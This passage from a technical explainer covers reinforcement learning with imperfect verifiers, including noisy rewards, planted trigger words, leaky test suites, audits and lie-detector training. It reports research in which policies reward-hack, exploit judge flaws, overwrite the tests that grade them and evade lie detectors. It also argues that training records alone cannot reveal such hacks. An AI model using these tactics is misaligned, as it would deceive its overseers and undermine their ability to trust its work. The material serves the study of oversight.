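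The experiment also doesn't settle whether noise only slows learning or also lowers the final accuracy. Accuracy was still lower with noisier verdicts when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the gap would eventually have closed.

At J = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. The early stage of training explains this better than the late stage, which Rad and colleagues connect it with. When 87% of programs are bad, a verifier that makes only false negatives passes very few programs, but all of them are good, and normalization gives these rare passes a large weight. A verifier that passes 70% of bad programs passes most programs, and only about 17% of those it passes are good. Their formula predicts that learning starts about 2.3 times faster with the first verifier. Late in training, the formula implies that false positives do less harm than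 false negatives, because the share of bad answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a good answer, compared with 1/t if it sometimes does.

The same calculation predicts that false negatives become the more harmful error once more than half of the answers are good. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough test. Mitsuhashi and colleagues trained two of the smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, under 36 combinations of error rates, and concluded that false negatives do more harm. The curves they fitted to their results support this conclusion less clearly. On the curve for the smaller model, which was right about half the time at best, a 50% rate of false positives alone lowers accuracy by about 14 points, and the same rate of false negatives lowers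 it by about 10. For the larger model, which was right more than 60% of the time with a perfect verifier, false negatives are slightly worse. This fits the predicted reversal, but the difference is small and each setting had only one run. The larger model's curve even predicts that a moderate amount of either error improves accuracy. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that false positives may have a useful regularizing effect, though they advise caution about the exact optimum.

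### Errors shared by a whole group

In some other experiments, a similar amount of noise reduced the model's performance much less. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the rewards for all four answers. With 40% of questions reversed, J is only 0.2, yet the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. With 50% reversed, J is 0, and training failed.

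Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions because they thought that reversing single answers would thin out the rewards and slow learning without much effect on the final score. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on short Python problems and found the opposite. Each problem had three unit tests, and an answer's reward was the share of tests it passed. They reversed 10% of the results in four ways and measured the average reward on separate problems at the end of training.

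| What they reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a whole group of answers | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for a whole group of answers | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All three tests, for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, for one answer | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors shared by the whole group did less harm than errors that affected answers separately, although most settings with errors were tested in only one or two runs. Normalization within the group explains the difference. When all eight answers to a question are right and the verifier returns only pass or fail, reversing the whole group's results makes all eight fail. They remain equal, so the model doesn't change. If the verifier instead has a 10% chance of reversing each result independently, at least one right answer fails in 57% of groups. When exactly one fails, it gets an advantage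 of −2.65, so training strongly discourages a correct answer.

In a mixed group, reversing every evaluation turns each advantage into its exact opposite. If this happens with probability f, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2f times its normal size. At f = 0.1 that is 80%, which slows learning by a factor of 1.25 throughout training. If errors instead affect answers separately at the same rate, σ also grows, and by the time 5% of answers are bad, learning is about half as fast as with a perfect verifier. The formula from *Rate or Fate?* assumes that errors affect each answer independently. Whole-group errors violate that assumption, and they slow learning less.

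Plesner and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B stayed within about one point of its clean score with up to 20% of groups reversed and within about two points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the one- and two-point differences. At 20%, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They redrew the reversals each time a problem came up, so no problem stayed reversed throughout training.

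This mechanism can't explain why the model in the mathematics experiment tolerated a 40% error rate, because Lv and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, which compares each answer's score with a second network's prediction instead of with the rest of its group. When the researchers reversed the scores on a question with four wrong answers, all four scored above the prediction and became more likely.

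Llama-3.1-8B did much worse under the same treatment, falling to 0% on MATH-500 when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions. J was 0.4, so the formula predicted slower learning rather than collapse. They attribute the failure to the model's weak reasoning ability, since it did poorly even with correct rewards.

The formula leaves out two things that may account for the difference. First, it tracks only the average update, which is safe when training takes enough small steps for random variation to cancel out. If 5% of answers are right and the experimenter reverses 30% of the verdicts, about 89% of the answers that pass are wrong. The average update still favours right answers, but it is small compared with the random variation. Second, the formula treats each question separately, but a real update changes how the model answers every question. Qwen also started at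 about 5%, so both models faced these odds at first. Qwen's accuracy rose quickly, probably because rewarding a few solutions drew out methods it could use on many problems, and the rewards then became more informative. Llama had less ability to draw out, and random variation may have damaged that ability before the average update could take effect.

### Limited training and the pull of the starting model

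Other experiments found accuracy losses that more training might not remove. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), El Mansouri and colleagues reversed verdicts on individual answers to mathematics problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the error rates.

Part of the loss may come from the fixed amount of training, because a slower learner has learned less by the time training stops. El Mansouri and colleagues also left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the model. When they restored it in a short test, the model trained on noisy rewards gained about six points.

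They also used a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which changes where training ends. Developers often add this penalty, known as a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, to keep a model from drifting into strange behaviour. It acts like a spring. The further the model moves from its starting point, the harder the penalty pulls it back, and learning stops where the pull equals the push from the rewards. If β is the strength of the penalty and p₀ is the share of bad answers at the start, Rad and colleagues showed that the balance point satisfies

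β × [ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) − ln(p/(1 − p))] = η (J/σ) p(1 − p)

A lower J weakens the push toward good answers but leaves the penalty's pull unchanged, so the model stops improving sooner. Suppose half the answers are bad at the start and β is a tenth of η. With a perfect verifier, training settles at about 7% bad answers. With the verifier that has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.4, it settles at about 24%, and further training does not close the gap. "Rate, not fate" holds only without the penalty, which Rad and colleagues switched off in their own experiments. When J is negative, the penalty helps by stopping the model from losing all its good answers.

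The same balance may explain why Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that extra computation did not close the gap between noisy and clean verifiers. They used a small KL penalty and made a single pass through the data, and report that rewards levelled off well before the end. They also added computation by generating more answers per question, from 8 up to 32, rather than by training for more steps. In the formula, larger groups of answers make each step less random but don't make the average step bigger.

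Sampling more answers per question helped at every noise level. In an additional test, the larger model did better with 64 answers per question and 30% of verdicts reversed than with four answers and perfect verdicts. An overseer can therefore sometimes make up for a noisy verifier by sampling sixteen times as many answers, but the same sampling with a better verifier would have produced better results.

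An overseer who knows the error rates can also correct for them. Subtracting FPR from each score and dividing by J gives a corrected score that averages 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. Normalization removes any constant shift or scale, so the correction has no effect if the training code applies it before normalizing. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore applied theirs afterwards. On mathematics problems, it improved results by up to 6.7 points when they estimated the error rates of real reward models from labelled examples. But dividing by J enlarges random fluctuations as much as the signal, so the correction becomes less useful as J approaches 0.

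A trained reward model can also score good and bad answers too similarly, even when it ranks them correctly. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B for 200 steps to give helpful answers to open-ended questions, using reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. The policy trained with the 85% model won only 4 percentage points more often than it lost against the policy trained with the 75% model, but 25 points more often against the policy trained with the 65% model. The 65% model's scores were also bunched around 0.5, so they separated good answers from bad ones only weakly. Lv and colleagues could not tell how much of the larger gap came from this weak separation and how much from incorrect rankings.

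### When random rewards improve a model

At J = 0, the formula predicts no average improvement, but one result seems to contradict this. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Llama and OLMo2, two other families of open models, improved little or got worse with random rewards.

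Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gain. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a word's probability. A typical limit on increases is 20%. A word with a probability of 0.9 can never reach that limit, because its probability would exceed 1, while a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards push words up and down equally often, but clipping restricts increases more for unlikely words, so the model's existing tendencies grow stronger. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to reason by writing code, which helped it solve problems. Rad and colleagues leave clipping out of their formula because its effect is much smaller than that of the rewards when steps are small. At J = 0, however, the average effect of the rewards is zero, so even a small bias from clipping could accumulate.

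Wu and colleagues suspect instead that the model's earlier training data included the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. On new problems that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable gains. If they are right, training with random rewards made it easier for the model to recall answers it had already memorised.

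Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's strength. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal and report that random rewards also improved some models outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved because the three groups used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The memorisation account best explains why the gain mostly disappeared on a newer test, but it explains the gains in other model families less well. More than one explanation may be partly right.

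In each of them, the model already had the mathematical ability, and the rewards only made it use that ability more often. Lv and colleagues produced a similar effect on purpose. They rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using 40 stock phrases of careful reasoning, such as "let me check", regardless of whether its answers were correct. This encouraged a useful habit, and the model's score on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, less than two points below the peak with rewards reversed on 40% of questions. The score then declined because nothing in the reward trained the model to stop. It kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space, sometimes after it had already found the right answer.

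This makes the 72.02% hard to interpret. Much of the rise from 5% may have come from a habit that almost any encouragement would have brought out. If so, the result is weak evidence of how well feedback with J = 0.2 can steer a model towards something it doesn't already tend to do. The habit did need some encouragement, since the same model failed to learn when the rewards were completely random.

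An overseer directs a system only if the system would have behaved differently had she wanted something else. Random rewards don't direct a system, because they don't depend on what she wants. Training on them improves the model if its strongest habit happens to suit her, but may otherwise strengthen a habit she dislikes. To distinguish direction from the strengthening of existing habits, experimenters can include a run with random rewards, test several model families and use problems written after the models were trained. The code experiments come closer to showing direction. Random verdicts added only 0.6 points, while accuracy rose from 13.4% to 20.8% as J increased, so most of the improvement depended on what the verdicts conveyed about the programs.

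## Why repeatable errors do more harm than random ones

Many of the mistakes that real evaluators make are not random but recur, and a policy can learn to set them off. An optimistic argument about human feedback overlooks this:

1. Neural networks learn well even when wrong labels far outnumber right ones.
2. Human ratings are noisy labels.
3. Errors in human ratings should therefore cost an AI system little.

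The first premise holds for scattered errors. In 2017 David Rolnick and colleagues found that networks could still learn to recognise handwritten digits when trained with many random labels for each correct one. Suppose every picture has one correct label and 20 drawn at random from the ten digits. On average, each digit gets two of the random labels, so the correct digit has three labels in total and every wrong digit has two. Wrong labels outnumber right ones by 18 to 3, but a network that learns the most common label still gets the digit right.

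In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that the second premise fails because human raters make regular, predictable errors rather than random ones. A system that learns their ratings therefore learns their errors too. If most raters read a 1 with a long upstroke as a 7, the network learns to label such pictures 7. These pictures may be so rare that the overall error rate is only 1%, but the network still gets them wrong, even though the network trained on 86% wrong labels gets its pictures right.

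Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. A digit classifier receives odd-looking 1s only as often as people write them, but a policy produces its own answers, and training makes it produce more of whichever answers the evaluator approves. In 2017, researchers used human judgments of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people watching.

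Yudkowsky also drew a much stronger conclusion, that a system which perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them. This conclusion concerns unlimited optimisation. Actual training starts from a model that has learned from human writing, often penalises moving far from that model, and stops after a limited number of steps. The harm from a repeatable error therefore depends on how strongly training optimises for the ratings.

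### How a rare trick can take over

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer. Before training, 30% are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of those. Another 69% are ordinary errors, of which it accepts 10%. The last 1% are a trick answer that is wrong but always passes. The starting error rates look good:

TPR = 0.90

FPR = (0.69 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 1) / 0.70 ≈ 0.11

J ≈ 0.79

Suppose training multiplies the share of each kind by exp(s × its acceptance rate), then rescales the shares to sum to one. Here s measures how strongly training favors kinds with higher acceptance rates. The resulting policy maximizes the average acceptance rate minus a KL penalty of strength 1/s, so a larger s lets the policy move further from the starting model.

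| s | Correct | Ordinary errors | Trick | Average acceptance | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 35% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 91% | 4% | 5% | 87% | 0.29 |
| 7 | 93% | 1% | 6% | 90% | 0.00 |
| 34 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 95% | −0.10 |
| 60 | 7% | 0% | 93% | 99% | −0.10 |

At first, training mostly removes ordinary errors, because they pass far less often than correct answers. The trick starts out 30 times rarer than correct answers. It passes only slightly more often than they do, so its frequency relative to theirs rises slowly, and the two become equally common at s = 34.

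The rule that J's sign sets the direction of learning still holds at every point. If c is the share of correct answers, then in this example

dc/ds = c(1 − c)J

and correctness peaks exactly where J reaches zero. But J falls during training, because the trick makes up more and more of the remaining bad answers. A J of 0.79 measured before training says which way learning will start, but not where it will end. The average acceptance rate gives no warning either, since it rises all the way.

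Making the trick rarer only delays the problem. If it starts at one answer in 10,000, it catches up with the correct answers at s = 80. Accepting more of the correct answers helps more. If the verifier accepts 99% of them, the trick catches up at s = 340, and if it accepts all of them, the trick has no advantage and stays at one for every 30 correct answers. False negatives are therefore more dangerous when a trick exists, because they give it its advantage over correct answers.

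Researchers at OpenAI saw a similar rise and fall in 2020 when they trained a model to write summaries. As they loosened the KL penalty, the score from a model of human preferences kept going up, but human readers liked the summaries better at first and then less and less.

### Planting a trigger in the verifier

Egashira and colleagues observed this by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers could compute the right answers, so they knew every error the verifier made. They started with a perfect verifier and added one faulty rule at a time. The table shows the share of 500 new sums that each of two models got right after training.

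| The verifier's fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before any training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

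Qwen lost about three points when the evaluator passed half of all wrong answers at random, but 85 points when the evaluator passed every answer that contained one particular word. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern.

The two trigger words had different effects because the models tended to answer differently after each one. After opening with "Certainly", the models mostly worked through the sum properly. Soon almost every answer passed, so the models had no differences between answers to learn from, and accuracy stalled. With "python", the models wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output. They couldn't run code, so the number was usually wrong, and training taught them to guess instead of doing the arithmetic.

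Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They took every answer that contained a trigger, worked out the advantage a perfect verifier would have given it, and averaged the results. In symbols, for the set Sₜ of answers containing trigger t,

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) × Σ A*(yᵢ)

where A* is the advantage under the perfect verifier. C is positive if answers containing the trigger tend to be better than others to the same question. They then trained OLMo 51 more times, using a different three-word phrase as the trigger each time. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

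| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | C | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions endlessly instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but did no harm. It was rarer at the start, and Egashira and colleagues think right answers without it displaced it before it could become common.

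The "python" rule was sometimes harmless too. A model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote the word during training, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. When the rule passed "python" answers only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier, probably because they could soon pass more often by doing the arithmetic. When it passed them 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps.

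A verifier that makes fewer errors can do more harm. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, accuracy stalled. When they had it accept near misses on only one side, it passed fewer wrong answers and so had a higher J at the start, but the models ended up worse. They suggest that the one-sided rule pushed the models towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

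Repeatable false negatives did much less damage, because a policy can learn to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first almost nothing passed. Qwen got around this by switching to Chinese, and OLMo by padding its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector misidentify them. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. A policy can't avoid the errors if the verifier rejects every answer on some subject, because no change of style will make those answers pass.

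### Leaky tests that did little harm

Someone chose those trigger words to cause trouble, so the flaws in an ordinary test suite are a fairer test. Zhang (2026) studied such flaws in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, with the main analysis fixed in advance. MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and an extended version adds about 105 more. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 exercises, rewarding it with the original tests in one condition and with the extra tests in the other, for five runs of 400 steps each.

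The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the better tests. The models trained on the better tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74) on exercises outside the training set, as measured by the extra tests. Zhang had decided beforehand to count a gap below 1.5 points as small.

Some of the extra reward did go to real bugs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and judged about 48% to be wrong. Many of the others failed only because the extra tests were faulty. But the rewarded mistakes did not spread. Their share of the rewards stayed flat for 400 steps and did not grow in 800-step runs with two other models. In the exercise with the most wrong programs of this kind, all 55 were different. Zhang also found most of the same wrong outputs in samples from the untrained models, so the leaky tests were rewarding mistakes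 the models already made rather than teaching new ones.

The "python" trick worked on every sum, so each reward for it made the model more likely to use it on all of them. A leaky test, by contrast, accepts a particular bug in a particular exercise. If a program passes one exercise despite mishandling negative numbers, the model learns little that would help it pass the next. Correct programs also pass the leaky tests, so the bug has no advantage over them. Wrong programs could still have become more common, because in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive. But they apparently had too little in common for training to turn them into a habit.

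Wrong answer keys fall between random errors and errors that a single trick can reliably trigger. The errors recur every time the question comes up, but no single trick triggers them all. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that replaced correct keys with wrong answers the model itself had given. This lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

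Language models used as judges more often have flaws that a policy can exploit on any question. Gupta and Joshi report that one policy learned to exploit its judge's tendency to favor stock openings, after which 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the policy settled on within about 170 steps. The researchers retrained that judge to reject the tricks they had found, and the collapses stopped. However, a new search found strings that fooled the retrained judge between 9% and 31% of the time.

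Not every policy finds such a flaw. In another experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, eight models could overwrite the tests that graded them, but only two learned to do it. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps.

Zhang's result is therefore good evidence that a leaky test suite doesn't always ruin training, but weak evidence that such a suite is safe for stronger models. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they improved by less than three points on new MBPP exercises even with the better tests, so there was little learning for the leaky tests to spoil. A more capable model might also find a shortcut that works across exercises, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs, which Zhang's small models showed no sign of doing.

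### When accepted errors grow

In the three-type example, the trick needed a higher acceptance rate to gain on correct answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that a trick can gain without one. The paper assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which it calls hacks. Let p be the share of all answers that pass, and q the share of passing answers that are hacks. The share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 30% to 50%, the reward goes up but the share of correct answers falls from 35% to 30%.

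Whether q grows depends on how the three kinds of answer are connected inside the model. For each kind, there is a direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises its log-probability fastest. Call these directions g for correct answers, h for hacks and n for rejected answers. Moya and colleagues prove that under idealised training, with exact and very small steps, the hacked share grows if and only if

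(h − g) · (g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

The first term, called leakage, is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. For example, a model that learns to write thoroughly because its correct answers are thorough may improve even more at writing wrong answers that look thorough. The second term, called hack bias, is never negative. It grows with q because hacks contribute more to each update when they already pass often.

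If the three kinds of answer share no parameters and each has its own logit, the first term equals −1 and the second equals 2q. Hacks then gain on correct answers only if they already make up more than half of passing answers. Real models share almost all their parameters between different kinds of answer, which can raise or lower that threshold. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness improved when hacks started at 10% of passing answers, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell throughout the recorded period when they started at 50%.

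The condition explains why a flaw that is harmless in one model can ruin another, but it is hard to use for prediction. It describes a single moment, and all its terms change as the model learns. The overseer would also need to know which accepted answers are wrong in order to calculate those terms.

### Why the training record cannot reveal them

Moya and colleagues prove that the record of training is not enough to detect hacks, even if it holds every question, answer, verdict and change to the model. They compare a world where every answer the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier, the questions and the training method are the same in both worlds, and none of them depends on which answers are correct, so training produces the same records with the same probabilities. Any alarm that uses only the record must therefore go off equally often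 in both worlds, which makes its detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate.

Overseers who know that some accepted answers are hacks still can't tell from the record which ones, because the record is consistent with any accepted answer being right or wrong. For the same reason, an automatic correction that uses only the record can't be guaranteed to make hacks rarer without also making correct answers rarer. If the hacks and the correct answers swapped places, the record would be the same, and a correction that had made only hacks rarer would instead make only correct answers rarer. The KL penalty has the same limitation, because it measures how far the model has moved, not whether it has moved towards the truth.

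These proofs treat every pattern of correctness that fits the verdicts as possible, but a person reading the record usually knows enough to rule some out. Anyone who saw a thousand answers consisting of "Thought Process:" would know something had gone wrong, because a heading is not an answer. The proofs imply that detecting such errors requires some knowledge of the task that the verifier lacks. An overseer may not have that knowledge when the error is subtle and she cannot follow the work.

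### Audits with true labels

Properly checking even some of the accepted answers supplies that knowledge. Moya and colleagues use the true labels from these audits to work out which change to the model would make the audited hacks less likely. They remove the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate and add the rest to the ordinary training step. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so if the acceptance rate stays the same, any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers. Without the removal step, the correction at first made both hacks and correct answers rarer in their simulation.

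The method was tested on a small language model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each question included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass the check with a wrong answer by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new questions, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer during training raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

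This case was easy to audit because there was one obvious hack, it made up half of the passing answers in the examples the model first learned from, and the audit labels were always right. The proof that the method works assumes that audits cover every hack the policy produces, so auditing only a quarter of the answers succeeded because the unaudited hacks resembled the audited ones. If hacks were as rare as the one in the three-type example, most audits would find nothing at first.

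Occasional access to a perfect verifier helps in a similar way. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth training step was enough to make most stalled runs progress slowly instead. Stopping the "python" collapse required the perfect verifier at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

An audit before training can also show which exercises will produce false reward. Zhang took 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The ranking of exercises by this count closely matched their ranking by false reward during training, with a correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false reward. The audit works for mistakes that the untrained model already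 makes and training then rewards, but it would miss a trick that the model almost never produces before training.

### Evaluators that get worse as the model improves

An audit also goes out of date when the model changes, because the evaluator then faces different errors. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a checker rejected 68% of a small model's wrong answers but only 17% of a much stronger model's. Correct answers from stronger models were only slightly easier to accept. If such a checker accepted 90% of correct answers from both models, its J would fall from 0.58 on the small model to 0.07 on the stronger one.

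Evaluators also tend to reject more correct answers when the questions are harder. According to Gupta and Joshi, the checkers rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of the problems and 49% in the hardest. An evaluator that rejected half of the correct answers and accepted 83% of the wrong ones would have a negative J, so training on its verdicts would make the model worse. As developers move to harder tasks and stronger models, they risk more of both kinds of error at once.

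Zhang found a similar pattern in code. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs without running them and scored how likely each was to be correct. It ranked a correct program above a false positive 89% of the time when a small model had written the programs, but 62% of the time when it had written them itself. Chance would be 50%. Another company's model did about equally badly on the programs DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written, so favouritism towards its own work doesn't seem to be the reason. The two sets of programs also differed in other ways, so the strength of the model that wrote them may not explain the whole gap.

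These comparisons are between different models, and a single policy may not follow the same path as it trains. Gupta and Joshi cite one direct observation, in which a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. Early in training, the judge was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly credited, and this later grew to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

Gupta and Joshi also report an experiment in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, at which random errors would only slow learning. The harm therefore suggests that the judges' errors followed patterns, or that the judges were less accurate on the policy's own answers than on the test set. These two figures are not general thresholds for safety.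 In other work that Gupta and Joshi survey, a much more accurate checker improved training by only 0.8 points, and a less accurate judge that used checklists trained better policies than more accurate judges did.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that do safety research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if the system has no intention to deceive. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes 90% of the noticeable ones and none of the others, 28 mistakes remain, and reviewers would notice only eight of them. The work has improved a great deal, but a clean review is now much weaker evidence that it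 is correct.

Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike any a human would make, which reviewers have no practice in spotting, and may produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. In most fields, later experiments would expose the errors, but in safety research the first sign of an error could be the release of a dangerous system. Their argument is mainly theoretical, and Zhang's experiment shows that hidden errors don't always multiply under training. But the argument holds even if they don't multiply, as long as the visible errors disappear first.

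### Training with a lie detector

Lie detectors can help catch errors that reviewers miss. A lie detector here is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and estimates whether an answer is deceptive. But training a model with a detector could teach it to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that such training can lead to either honesty or evasion.

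They simulated reviewers who preferred a convincing lie to the truth unless the detector flagged it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share d of lies at random, the average lie earns

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

which is less than the 1 point for honesty as soon as d exceeds one third. A detector with random misses would therefore only have to catch slightly more than a third of lies to make honesty pay. In the experiments, models that learned by trying out their own answers still lied most of the time until the detector caught roughly three quarters. The difference suggests that the misses followed a pattern and that the models learned to tell the kinds of lie that got through.

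Above that level, the same training produced mostly honest models. A stronger KL penalty towards an honest starting model also helped, as did training on a fixed set of written answers. A model trained on fixed answers cannot learn by trial and error which lies go undetected, and it lied much less often even with weaker detectors. All three remedies fit the three-type example. A better detector shrinks the trick's advantage, a stronger KL penalty limits how far training moves the policy, and fixed answers keep the policy from finding the trick.

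Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that larger models evaded a lie detector less often than smaller ones. Checkers that read only the finished answer do worse against stronger models, but this detector reads activations, and larger models represent honest and deceptive answers more distinctly. Even with the detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies after training made up 34% of the answers from a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% of those from one with 405 billion.

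The detector also has to learn from the right examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on text from other models, then applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model's answers. At its most sensitive settings, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones. In their method, a trusted expert reviews every flagged answer, so a detector with that many false alarms saves the expert little time.

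## Choosing among a stronger system's answers with an unreliable judge

An overseer can have a system write several answers and let her evaluator pick one, instead of training the system on the evaluator's verdicts. The system then never learns which mistakes the evaluator misses. The evaluator's errors still matter, because she may use a wrong answer that it accepts.

### Why more samples stop helping

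Let c be the share of the system's answers that are correct. Correct answers that pass make up c × TPR of the total, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − c) × FPR. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

c × TPR / (c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR)

Suppose 30% of answers are correct, and the evaluator accepts 80% of correct answers (its TPR) and 20% of wrong ones (its FPR). Then 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, of the accepted answers are correct. Resampling until an answer passes doesn't change this figure, because each new answer has the same chance of being correct and the evaluator's error rates stay the same. On a harder task, where 3% of answers are correct, only 11% of the answers it accepts are correct. Its error rates are the same, but wrong answers now outnumber correct ones by so much that most of the accepted answers are wrong.

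If the overseer chooses at random among the answers that pass, and gets nothing if none do, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer after N samples. It is the share of passing answers that are correct, multiplied by the chance that at least one answer passes. The latter is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s is the share of all answers that pass.

| Samples | 30% correct: at least one is right | 30% correct: chosen answer is right | 3% correct: at least one is right | 3% correct: chosen answer is right |
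|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% | 3% | 2% |
| 5 | 83% | 57% | 14% | 8% |
| 10 | 97% | 63% | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 95% | 11% |

With a single sample, the evaluator lowers the success rate, because it rejects a fifth of the correct answers and there is no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar found this with a software agent that fixed 32.5% of reported bugs on its first attempt. Filtering those attempts through a language model reduced the figure to 25.1%.

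For selection, the ratio TPR/FPR matters more than J. An accepted answer's odds of being correct are the original odds multiplied by that ratio, which is 4 in the example. Three evaluators with the same J of 0.6 can therefore give very different results when 30% of answers are correct:

- With a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.4, 52% of accepted answers are correct.
- With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, 63% are.
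- With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0, all of them are.

An evaluator that rejects some correct answers increases the number of samples needed. If it also accepts some wrong answers, those rejections lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. With a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.2, cutting the true positive rate (TPR) from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers that share from 63% to 46%. To make 90% of accepted answers correct on the harder task, an evaluator with a TPR of 0.8 would need an FPR below 0.3%.

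### What happens with real tests

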